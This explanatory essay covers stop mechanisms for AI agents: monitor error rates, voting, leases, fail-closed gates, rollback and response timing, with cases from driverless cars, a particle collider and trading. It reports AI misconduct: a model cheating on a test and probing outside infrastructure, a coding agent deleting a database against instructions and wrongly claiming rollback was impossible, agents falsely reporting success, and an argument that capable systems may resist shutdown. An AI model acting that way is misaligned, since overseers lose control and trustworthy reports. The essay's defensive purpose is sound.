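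In the only large comparison, human reviewers did worse than the classifier. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty prompts. People may take more care over their own files than in a test environment, but Claude Code users in general approve 97 per cent of the prompts they see. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to give the classifier more context, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

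Monitors that read a network's internal activity are appealing because they do not depend on what an agent writes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet hostile instructions hidden in their data. With the threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the monitors caught one or two of the 38 cases that should have triggered an alarm. At 10 per cent, they caught 20 to 22, but they also raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 harmless cases, about twice the intended rate. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the main monitor would have had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of raising so many false alarms. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of work may therefore not hold on another, and with a latch the extra false alarms would become lockouts.

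*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that report success when they have failed. A small statistical program that counts words and applies decision trees caught 72 per cent of the false reports while flagging one run in ten. The best AI judge caught 13 per cent at the same flagging rate. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and the paper recommends using it to choose which runs people should examine, rather than letting it act alone.

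*CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that agents' reports of their own trouble are unreliable, though relying on them would take less effort. The weaker of two agents solved 113 of 361 tasks and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never admitted failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were false. A tripwire on admitted failure would therefore have worked only on the weaker agent.

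OpenAI's internal monitor produces a manageable number of alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, from tens of millions of agent sessions, and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day across the company, and many came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. But the monitor reviews a session up to 30 minutes after it ends, which may be too late to stop anything. The number of alerts also doesn't show how many real problems the monitor missed.

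### Voting among monitors

Aircraft and nuclear plants have long dealt with unreliable sensors by installing three and acting when two agree. A single faulty sensor can then neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If three independent monitors each give a false alarm with probability p, the chance that at least two do so on the same check is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A latch can require alarms from at least two of three independent monitors. If each monitor has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of a false lock is about three in a million per check, or 0.3 per cent over a day of 1,000 checks. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of real dangers, the vote misses 2.8 per cent. Voting therefore reduces both false locks and misses, whereas moving a single monitor's threshold reduces one and increases the other.

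| Arrangement | Chance of a false lock in a day | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 63% | 10% |
| Three monitors, any one trips | 95% | 0.1% |
| Three monitors, two must agree | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Three monitors, all must agree | 0.0001% | 27% |
| Two must agree, a tenth of errors shared | 10% | 3.3% |
| Two must agree, half of errors shared | 39% | 5.7% |

The last two rows show what happens when the monitors are not independent. Suppose that a tenth of each monitor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading phrase that they all misread. Voting can't remove these shared errors. They produce a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks, which makes the daily chance of a false lock roughly thirty times what it would be with independent monitors. The miss rate hardly changes because misses were already much more common than false alarms, at 2.8 per cent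 with independent monitors, so the shared errors add little.

AI monitors can share many causes of failure. Three copies of one model, for example, have the same training and will tend to misread the same things. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from one kind of mistake, in which the classifier recognised the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Asking the same model two more times would probably produce the same mistake.

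Different kinds of monitor share errors too. In the study with paid testers, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. The humans caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a human check would have cut misses only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. On AgentDojo, a monitor of the agent's visible behaviour and one that also used the network's internal activity made identical decisions on all 38 cases at the looser threshold, so the extra information made no difference there. The false-success study is more encouraging. The scores of its small program and the AI judge had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and each caught failures that the other missed.

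Two-out-of-three voting discards any alarm that only one monitor raises, so it misses dangers that only one monitor can detect. Voting suits monitors that look for the same thing. If they look for different things, each has to be able to trip the latch on its own, which is tolerable only if each rarely gives a false alarm. A decoy credential can meet that standard, but a classifier with a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate can't, so its lone alarms are better used to refuse an action or call a person.

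### Whether danger shows itself first

A tripwire prevents harm only if something detectable happens before the harm does. The F-16 always meets this condition, because an aircraft must head towards the ground before hitting it. The guarantee is weaker for AI agents. A check between the model and its tools always receives a harmful instruction before it runs, but may not recognise it as harmful. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Auto mode would block it because the user never named that job.

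Harm can also build up slowly. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview by the Institute for Security and Technology with three of its researchers, describes loss of control over AI as a gradual erosion of oversight, in which early signs are often dismissed as glitches. The researchers propose five severity levels. At Level 4, people may no longer be able to reverse the damage, so a tripwire must be set at Level 3 or below to be useful.

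This problem is most severe for capability thresholds. An AI system with almost any definite goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A system capable enough to cross a dangerous threshold might therefore be capable enough to prevent its own shutdown, and the test would detect the danger too late. The threshold has to be well below that point, so it will stop systems that aren't yet dangerous.

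Dangerous behavior sometimes triggers a warning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The institute also built a monitor to count cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its counts as a lower bound.

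The usual objection to tripwires is that they catch only what their designers thought to specify and were able to observe. Designers can partly answer this by specifying what is allowed instead of what is dangerous. Auto mode's classifier, for example, treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Nobody has to foresee the particular mistake, but unusual but harmless actions will also set off the tripwire.

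Using several different kinds of signals also helps, because a danger would have to appear normal on all of them to go undetected. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't sway it. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning might detect an intention before the agent acts on it.

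When nobody can observe a danger, the remaining option is to set the latch when observation is lost. This works well if a monitor crashes or a log stops arriving, but badly if the monitor keeps running and becomes less informative, because a lack of alerts from a weak monitor looks just like good behaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats this decline as a real possibility and describes several ways it could happen. An operator can check for it by giving the monitor known dangerous cases, much as Apollo did, and locking the agent if the share the monitor catches falls below a set limit. However, someone has to invent those cases, so a high score is weak evidence about kinds of danger that nobody has thought of yet.

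## The state in which the system is held

The designer has to choose beforehand what condition the agent stays in between a latch tripping and its reset. Switching everything off, the obvious choice, does not always make a system safe. When an electric door lock loses power, its bolt either springs back or stays shut, depending on how the manufacturer built it. A fire exit needs a lock that opens when the power is cut, while a medicine store needs one that stays shut.

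A system does not have to be off to be in a safe state. The simulated plant's pressure interlock, for example, left the reactor's feed running. In a fail-safe design, a breakdown in the protection, such as a broken sensor, wire or program, also leads to the safe state. The equivalent rule for permissions is to fail closed, which means the system refuses an action if the check on it gives no valid answer. An agent held this way may be fully switched on. It can keep reading its notes and producing text, but the system refuses any action it attempts.

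### A signal that must keep arriving

Engineers usually design fail-safe equipment to run only while a signal is present. On a goods train, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released. If a wagon breaks loose, the pipe parts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, even if nobody has noticed. Many emergency stop buttons work on the same principle. Current flows through the button's circuit while the machine is running, and pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit, which stops the machine. If the circuit carried current only when someone pressed the button, a cut wire would disable the button, and the operator would not find out until they pressed it in an emergency.

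A shutdown command sent to an AI agent over a network does nothing if the message never arrives. A fail-safe design instead lets the agent act only while its monitor keeps sending a regular all-clear signal, so a crashed monitor or a failed network stops the agent.

The all-clear has to come from the classifier that checks the actions. If a monitor sends it on a separate timer, the all-clear can continue after the classifier has frozen. It is better for each all-clear to include the number of the last action the classifier finished checking. If the classifier freezes, that number stops rising, and the system can treat this as a lost signal.

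### Refusing when there is no answer

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the fail-closed rule to company agents. A central check decides whether to allow each action, and up to four other layers (network, identity, machine and data) carry out the decision. The action goes ahead only if every layer that applies to it confirms. Tallam traces the rule to "fail-safe defaults", one of Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles.

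The rule makes the agent depend on all of those layers. Suppose each of the five works 99.9 per cent of the time, and so is down for about nine hours a year. If they fail independently and an action needs all of them, the agent cannot act for about 44 hours a year. Operators who find this too much downtime may let actions through whenever a check is down, which engineers call failing open. But then anyone who wants to get past the check, including the agent, has a reason to make it crash. Tallam has measured the speed of the decision software, which takes a few millionths of a second per decision, but has not yet tested the whole design with live agents.

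### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for office computers that kept local copies of files from a central server. The server couldn't safely change a file while a computer was relying on its copy. With a lease, a computer may use its copy for, say, ten seconds and then has to check with the server again. Before changing the file, the server asks the leaseholders to agree. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. It can tell from the clock alone that an unreachable computer no longer has the right to use its copy.

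A lease, which expires unless renewed, can also stop an AI system. Suppose an agent can send email on a 60-second lease, which its operator's server renews as long as the monitor detects no problem. At noon, just after a renewal, the operator loses contact with the agent, but the agent can still reach the mail server. The mail server refuses its messages by 12:01, so at one message every two seconds the agent can send about 30. With a one-hour access token issued at noon, it could keep sending until one o'clock, for a total of 1,800 messages.

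The operator could try to revoke the hour-long token early, but the revocation has to reach every service that accepts the token. Gray and Cheriton found the same weakness in the Andrew file system, which in effect gave out leases that never expired and relied on the server to announce changes. If an announcement didn't arrive, a computer could keep using an outdated file for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check.

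The 1989 design relies on the computer holding the lease to stop when time runs out. An agent may not be that trustworthy, so the mail server has to check the expiry time itself on every request. Checking only at login would let an open session outlive the lease. The server also needs an accurate clock, because it would accept expired leases if its clock were slow.

Leases can't be made as short as one likes. If the server grants a term *t*, delivery takes *m*, and the two clocks may disagree by up to *ε*, Gray and Cheriton's holder can safely use it for

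max(0, *t* − *m* − *ε*)

If delivery takes a tenth of a second and clocks are uncertain by one second, a 60-second lease gives 58.9 usable seconds and a one-second lease gives none. A zero-length lease is a gate, because the holder must ask before every use, while a lease that never ends is an ordinary password. In the file traffic that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut checking messages to a tenth of the number needed with a zero-length lease, and the server's total load was within 5 per cent of its load with endless leases. Agents make different kinds of request, so the right length will differ, but these figures suggest that long-lived tokens may save much less work than people would expect from their convenience.

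Short leases cause more false stops. If the server that renews leases fails for five minutes, every agent on a 60-second lease loses its permissions. With hour-long tokens that expire at scattered times, only about one agent in twelve would lose them.

A lease alone gives only a self-resetting stop, because the agent gets a new lease when the connection returns. To make the stop latch, the server that renews leases has to store the trip and refuse renewals until the reset. If that server restarts and has lost its record of the leases it granted, it should treat old leases as valid for one full term, as Gray and Cheriton's file server does.

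Leases suit systems that run in many copies. For files that hundreds of computers share, Gray and Cheriton's server broadcasts one renewal to all of them. When it needs to change such a file, it leaves the file out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases to expire. An operator could stop 700 agents the same way without knowing where any of them was running. Leases can also cover an agent's helpers. In Tallam's design, an agent can use only permissions that every agent above it in the chain of delegation also holds, and only until those permissions expire. But an expired lease does not stop an agent from using a password it has stolen from somebody else.

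### What a halt leaves behind

A lapsed lease stops new actions, and ending the agent's session stops the agent's own program, but neither deals with what the agent has already started. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one, and a latch ends its session partway through account 6,201. The agent has also started a script that deletes old invoices, scheduled an email to all customers for six o'clock, and assigned two helper agents to check the results.

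| Left behind | After the agent stops | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A half-made change inside one database | The database normally discards it when the connection closes | Yes, automatically |
| Account 6,201, copied to the new system but still in the old one | It stays in both | Yes, if a log shows how far the move had got |
| The deletion script | It keeps running until someone ends it | Only from a backup |
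| The six o'clock email | It goes out on time | Yes, until six |
| The helper agents | They carry on until someone stops them or their leases lapse | It depends on what they did |
| 6,200 welcome messages | Customers already have them | No |

The latch should hold the state of the whole job. If it covers only the agent, for example, a scheduled email could still tell customers to log in to a system that doesn't have their accounts.

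### Asking a program to stop, and forcing it

There are two ways to end the agent's own program. In cooperative cancellation, the operator's request sets a marker that the program looks for at certain checkpoints. When the program finds it, it finishes its current step, closes its files and exits. The agents in the hardened assistant *enclawed* work this way, checking for a stop between actions. In forced termination, the operating system ends the program immediately, even if it is halfway through writing a file.

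Letting a program stop itself at a checkpoint leaves less to clean up than forcing it to end, but the program may never stop. A single command that runs for an hour contains no checkpoint, and a program that has hung won't reach the next one. The common compromise is to request a stop first, then force the program to end if it is still running after a deadline.

If an AI model decides how to wind down, an agent that tripped the latch by trying to delete backups gets to choose which files to clean up. It is safer for conventional software to do the cleanup from a log, without input from the model. Tallam lists narrowing an agent's permissions, as well as pausing it, as ways to interrupt it, and narrowing them fits here. The program could keep permission to complete or cancel the open account transfer and lose all its other permissions.

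The order of an agent's steps can also make forced termination fairly harmless. If the agent always copies an account, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, a stop at any moment leaves at worst a duplicate. If it deletes the original first, a stop before it writes the copy loses the account. Designers can require the safer order even when they can't guarantee a clean exit.

### What rollback can undo

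Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. Databases have supported it for decades, but it is rare in agent software. Metere compared *enclawed* with eleven other tools, including chat programs, agent frameworks and content filters, and found that none had an equivalent to its rollback. Some of those tools take no actions, so they have nothing to roll back. *enclawed* keeps its record in memory and by default caps it at half of the machine's total, which limits how much an operator can reverse.

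Even with a complete record, an operator may be unable to undo everything an agent did, or to undo it without losing other work. Restoring last night's database removes the agent's changes, but also the orders that staff took this morning. The restoration must also leave the logs intact, or it will erase the evidence of what went wrong. Outside the operator's own systems, there is usually no earlier state to return to. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money but doesn't undo the rent payment that bounced in the meantime.

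Robots show this limit clearly, because a robot can't undo dropping an object. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts monitoring, recovery and human override in a layer separate from the robot's AI, and reports 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. When conditions changed during a task, the layer reduced the rate at which robots continued unsafely from 100 to 22 per cent. Recovery succeeded in about 91 per cent of cases, but the layer detected only 61 per cent of the violations that arose during execution, which limits how much the high recovery rate helps.

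### When no state is safe

An idle billing agent does no harm while its operator sorts out the accounts, but a car on a public road has no similarly harmless state to be held in. Two incidents in San Francisco show why.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car couldn't avoid hitting her. According to Cruise, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map data kept the software from recognising that.

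*ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record on the case from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the subsequent recall of 950 vehicles. The defect was that a car could try to leave traffic "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response. Cruise told NHTSA that with the new software, the car in this case would have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, since a stopped car in a live lane may cause another crash. Cruise had planned for the car either to stay where it was or to pull over, but the software chose between the two based on a single classification, made just after a collision, when an error could do the most harm. Moving to a safer place can itself hurt someone, so after a collision with a person, the car should stay still unless it has positive evidence that the way is clear, including under the car.

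Two years later, the problem was cars that stayed still. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars halted in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't receive an answer.

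SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than vehicles, because Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cautions that San Francisco's records can't fully show the effect on emergency services.

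Waiting for confirmation is a fail-closed rule, and it is a good one for a single car at a dark junction. It broke down because one event made hundreds of cars need the same remote operators at the same time. Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has per car, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose 800 cars are out, and 50 operators each handle two requests a minute. If each car needs help once per hour of driving, about seven cars are standing still at any moment. If each needs help after every five minutes of driving, the operators can't keep up, the average wait rises to three minutes, and about 300 cars are standing still.

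Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer people check whether a crossing is safe.

Pulling over was the right response to the power cut, but the wrong one when a pedestrian was under the car. No single resting condition suits a car in every situation, so its designers have to rank several and decide what evidence the car needs before using each. They also need to plan for the lowest-ranked one, in which the car has stopped in a bad place and firefighters have to move it.

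### Handing the work to something simpler

Some AI systems have a similar problem because other services rely on them. If a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud and a latch stops the model, a payment system that fails closed blocks every customer's payments. One that fails open lets fraudulent payments through unscreened until the reset. Song and colleagues give this as a reason off-switches are hard to build, because critical tasks such as driving have to pass to specialised systems that limit the risk after a shutdown.

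The bank's fallback could be the simple rules it used before the model, with a lower limit on each payment and staff to review doubtful cases. This is the same idea as the backup controller that takes over an aircraft from a pilot or a neural network. Customers get worse service, but the bank can leave the latch closed for as long as the investigation takes. Without a fallback, the bank will be under pressure to reset the latch within the hour.

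The fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces. If the model's judgement tripped the latch, a second copy of the model is unsuitable, and a different model from the same company may have learned the same mistake. In fraud detection, hand-written rules catch less than a model does, but their behaviour is easier to predict.

The fallback also has to cope with the load. If the bank handles a million payments a day and the rules send 2 per cent of them to staff, that makes 20,000 cases a day. A team that can review only 3,000 a day will fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did. The bank will only learn this in time if it practises, for example by running on the fallback for one day every few months.

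Safety work can depend on AI too. When Claude Mythos 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, the cyber-defenders who had been allowed to use it lost access. Whoever orders such a withdrawal should know beforehand what the defenders will use instead.

### The safe state in European law

Under the current wording of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the "'stop' button or a similar procedure" for a high-risk AI system must be one that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". This duty falls on providers and applies "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can build such measures into the system or identify them for the organisation using it to put in place, so that organisation may have to provide the fallback.

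Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, and its phrase "come to a halt" is awkward for a system that is safest when it keeps working in a reduced form. The article also doesn't require the halt to last. A system that restarted itself a minute after someone pressed the stop button might be hard to defend as safe, but the wording doesn't forbid it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Equivalent requirements for machinery are due in the separate machinery rules by the 2028 date. Article 14 doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent unless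 someone puts it to a high-risk use.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same version to private employers for years without adding a stop button.

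## How fast the latch must be

Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt it requires, but a latch that detects the right condition and holds the right state still fails if it closes after the harm has happened. The available time runs from the onset of the dangerous condition to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The response time runs from the same onset until the system is in its safe state, and it must be shorter than the available time.

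### How a particle collider protects itself

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, splits the response time into five parts. The example is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres round beneath the French-Swiss border, in which the physics laboratory CERN smashes beams of protons together. The collider's protection has to detect a fault, decide whether to act, signal the decision and operate the equipment. The machine then needs time to settle into its protected state. The timing condition is

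detection + decision + signalling + actuation + settling < available time

Designers need a margin, because protection that only just meets this condition will no longer meet it if the equipment slows down or a fault develops faster than expected.

At its design intensity, each beam stores 362 megajoules, about the energy of 87 kilograms of TNT. Losing one megajoule of that in the wrong place, or 0.3 per cent of the beam, can severely damage the machine. When a monitor finds trouble, the interlock system orders a beam dump, which steers the beam out of the ring. Sakharov gives these times, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

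| Event | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| The beam completes one lap | 89 |
| A monitor detects a fault in a magnet's current | about 20 |
| A monitor detects protons leaving the beam | about 80 |
| The interlock and dump systems empty the ring | up to 280 |
| Failures that can outrun a dump | about 270 or less |
| Failures slow enough for a dump, in principle | about 1,000 or more |

A dump that starts when protons go astray takes about 360 microseconds, or four laps. That is fast enough for a fault that takes a millisecond to do damage, but not for one that throws the beam off course within a lap or two. For those faster faults, CERN relies on collimators and absorbers rather than a faster dump. These are blocks of robust material placed where stray protons will hit them before reaching the magnets. They are already in place when the failure begins, so this protection doesn't depend on detecting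 the fault or deciding to respond.

For slower faults, the collider gains time by monitoring earlier signs. When a magnet's power supply fails, the current changes several laps before the beam drifts far enough to lose protons, so monitoring the current lets the collider dump the beam sooner. The proton-loss monitors also add up their readings over twelve periods, from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, because a small loss that continues can overheat a magnet just as a burst can. For the same reason, an AI monitor could count an agent's refused actions over the last minute, day and month.

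How fast a latch must be depends on which harm it is meant to prevent, because one fault can cause different harms at different times. In a particle accelerator, lost protons may warm a magnet enough to stop it superconducting well before they damage it, so a beam dump that is too late to prevent an interruption in operation may still save the magnet.

### Delay moves the trip point

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 30 metres at full speed, so the driver has to notice the obstacle from at least 70 metres away. For speed *v*, deceleration *a* and delay *t*,

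distance needed = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If a designer forgot the delay and set a warning to sound at 40 metres, the car would have 10 metres left when the brakes came on. It would hit the obstacle at about 17 metres per second, not much slower than without braking.

A spending limit for AI agents needs the same correction. Suppose a company can tolerate a loss of $10,000, its agents can spend $50 a second, and a stop takes 60 seconds to reach all of them. The agents could spend another $3,000 after the latch trips, so it has to trip at $7,000. The lower limit causes more false trips, because some legitimate jobs also cost $7,000. If the stop took ten minutes, the agents could spend $30,000 after the trip, and no limit would be low enough. The company would have to stop the agents faster, slow their spending, or check each payment before it goes out.

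Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, study industrial plants in which an attack has used up the margin needed for recovery before anyone detects it, a condition they call "too late to recover". In their water-treatment example, the tank normally stands at 80 units and overflows above 100, and an alarm sounds at 90. The control system checks the level only at intervals, so the level has reached 96 when recovery begins. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but this takes about three seconds. The water rises another 4.5 units in that time, at 1.5 units a second, so it reaches 100.5 and the tank overflows. To prevent this, recovery had to begin by the time the level reached 95.5, a third of a second earlier.

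A test of the alarm alone would have counted this example as a success, because the alarm detected the problem. Abbas and colleagues tested two published attack detectors and found that 72 per cent of the attacks caught by one, and 80 per cent of those caught by the other, were already past recovery by the time they were detected. These shares depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. The *RISK* software searches for scenarios in which it is too late to recover, and 76 per cent of those it generated and validated met that condition. For two earlier tools that don't search for it, the shares were only 7 and 8 per cent.

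Delay can also make the safe state unsafe. In 170 of the 392 too-late cases that Abbas and colleagues confirmed, operators could still carry out the recovery, but this created a new hazard. For example, the standard response to an overheating reactor is to vent gas into a scrubber that neutralises it. If the reactor has run hot for too long, there may be more gas than the scrubber can handle, and the plant may release some of it untreated.

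An AI agent reaches a comparable state once it copies a password to an outside website. Stopping the agent no longer protects the account, and someone has to change the password before anyone else uses it.

### What agents can do before a stop

The number of actions that a group of agents can take between the onset of trouble and the stop is

exposure = agents × actions per second × response time

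If 100 agents each take two actions a second, they take 1,000 actions during an automatic stop that takes 5 seconds. If a person has to read an alert and decide, and the whole process takes 30 minutes, the agents take 360,000 actions.

The kind of action matters more than these totals. If 360,000 actions are all edits to documents with a full version history, the company can restore yesterday's copies. A single payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Suppose one action in a million does irreversible harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such action is then 0.1 per cent over 1,000 actions and 30 per cent over 360,000, so a faster stop is well worth having. But if the agent's next action is the harmful one, a stop that allows even one more action is too late.

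Speed matters most when harm builds up from many small actions, as it did at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. Knight had missed one of its eight servers in a software update, and old code on that server started running when the stock market opened on August 1, 2012. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order, Knight's system made four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the company lost more than $460 million. That is an average of about 1,500 trades a second and $10 million in losses a minute.

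No single trade did much damage, so a latch could have prevented most of the loss even after the fault began. A limit on trades per customer order would have tripped almost at once. Knight had no such limit, and its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. One repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code there too. Ninety-seven automatic emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and staff didn't generally read them. Turning the system off would have been quick, but staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. A latch saves that time because its designer has already decided to stop the system without waiting for anyone to understand the fault.

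### When one action is enough

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the agent out. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and he had told the agent to make no further changes. The deletion took one command and finished in seconds. An automatic stop 5 seconds after the deletion would have saved no more data than a stop half an hour after it.

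If an action does all its harm as soon as it takes effect, no stop applied afterwards can meet the timing condition, but a gate can because it acts beforehand. Lemkin's instruction wasn't a gate, because nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which would keep an agent's experiments away from live data.

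The agent had reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Stopping the agent after the deletion could not have restored it, but a rollback could because a copy already existed, much as the collider's absorbers are already in place when they are needed. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the system around it, and a company can make many actions reversible by keeping backups that its agents can't change or delete.

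Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own names. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), they compare three kinds of control. Review catches and blocks harmful actions, reversibility undoes them, and prevention makes them impossible. They prove that when an agent can do irreversible harm, no amount of review or reversibility can make up for a lack of prevention.

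They measure risk by expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of an agent's sessions. In their illustration, the harshest scenario has a catastrophic action in about 0.59 per cent of sessions, and each one costs at least $50,000. Even if every other session cost nothing, catastrophes would make up 59 of every 100 sessions in the worst 1 per cent. The average loss there would be at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500, and the limit is $2,500. For a minimum loss θ, a catastrophe probability *p* and a worst share *w* of sessions, the general result is

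average loss in the worst sessions ≥ θ × min(1, *p* / *w*)

This bound doesn't depend on review or reversibility, so a company can calculate it before designing either. The simulated average is higher, at about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Losses in the model fall in proportion to the share of catastrophes prevented, so meeting the limit would require preventing more than 98 per cent of them.

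The proof rests on four assumptions. Three are mostly technical: losses add up, review and reversibility reduce recoverable losses smoothly, and the risk measure takes the worst case from a finite list of scenarios. The fourth is that only prevention affects catastrophic losses. This amounts to assuming that review can't intercept an irreversible action, which is most of what the theorem concludes. Nagaraj and Lee state this in their abstract.

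The fourth assumption is true of a stop applied after the action but false of a gate, because a gate can refuse the action. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation without that assumption, in which more review did reduce catastrophes, but only to a floor of about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. That is 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year, or one about every eighteen months at 1,000 sessions a year. The numbers are illustrative, but a gate protects against irreversible harm only as far as its error rate allows, so a company that runs enough sessions may still need to remove the dangerous ability altogether.

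A second result in the same work is that every policy for monitoring agents while they run leaves the same chance of an eventual catastrophe. This assumes commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that the rate of irreversible events doesn't depend on what the monitor does. The assumption fails when an earlier sign, such as an agent probing for a way out of its test environment, trips the latch before the agent does anything irreversible.

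### What a gate costs

Every action that a gate checks has to wait for the answer. If an agent takes *s* seconds over an action, and a share *f* of its actions go through a check lasting *g* seconds, then

average time per action = *s* + *fg*

An agent that takes two actions a second has *s* = 0.5. Checking every action with a model that needs one second raises the average time per action to 1.5 seconds, so the agent works at a third of its former speed. If only 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible and the gate checks only those, the average is 0.51 seconds, and the slowdown is barely noticeable.

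Human checks take far longer. If a person spends five minutes on each of those irreversible actions, the average check time across all actions is 3.5 seconds. At any moment, about 86 of 100 agents would be waiting for a reviewer, so they would need about 86 reviewers working without a break. If only one action in 10,000 needed a person, about six reviewers would be enough.

The company could instead slow the system. To limit the exposure to 1,000 actions with a 30-minute response, each of the 100 agents could act only once every three minutes, which is 360 times slower than before.

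| Arrangement for 100 agents | Average time per action | Actions in 30 minutes | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.5 s | 360,000 | Takes effect |
| One-second check on everything | 1.5 s | 120,000 | Checked first |
| One-second check on the irreversible 1% | 0.51 s | 353,000 | Checked first |
| Five-minute human check on the same 1% | 3.5 s | 51,000 | Checked first |
| No gate, one action every three minutes | 180 s | 1,000 | Takes effect |

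Slowing the agent down is the worst choice in this comparison if the danger lies in a single action, because the agent can still take that action later. It makes more sense when harm builds up, as at Knight Capital, or when nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Gating only the irreversible actions is the way to deal with a single harmful action that adds by far the least overhead, but somebody has to identify the irreversible actions correctly. A command that changes a setting may look harmless but cause a deletion overnight. The cautious rule is to treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible until somebody has shown that it isn't, which raises *f* and therefore the overhead.

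Fixed rules can check every action because the delay they add is negligible. A sensible arrangement would also have a model check actions that might be irreversible, and a person check the very few that could do serious damage.

Some systems can delay an action's effect without making the agent wait. An outgoing email can sit in a queue for an hour, and a deleted record can stay recoverable for 30 days. These holds give the operator time to respond that they would otherwise not have. The hold has to be longer than the operator's response time, so a ten-minute email queue is little use to a company that takes half an hour to answer an alert.

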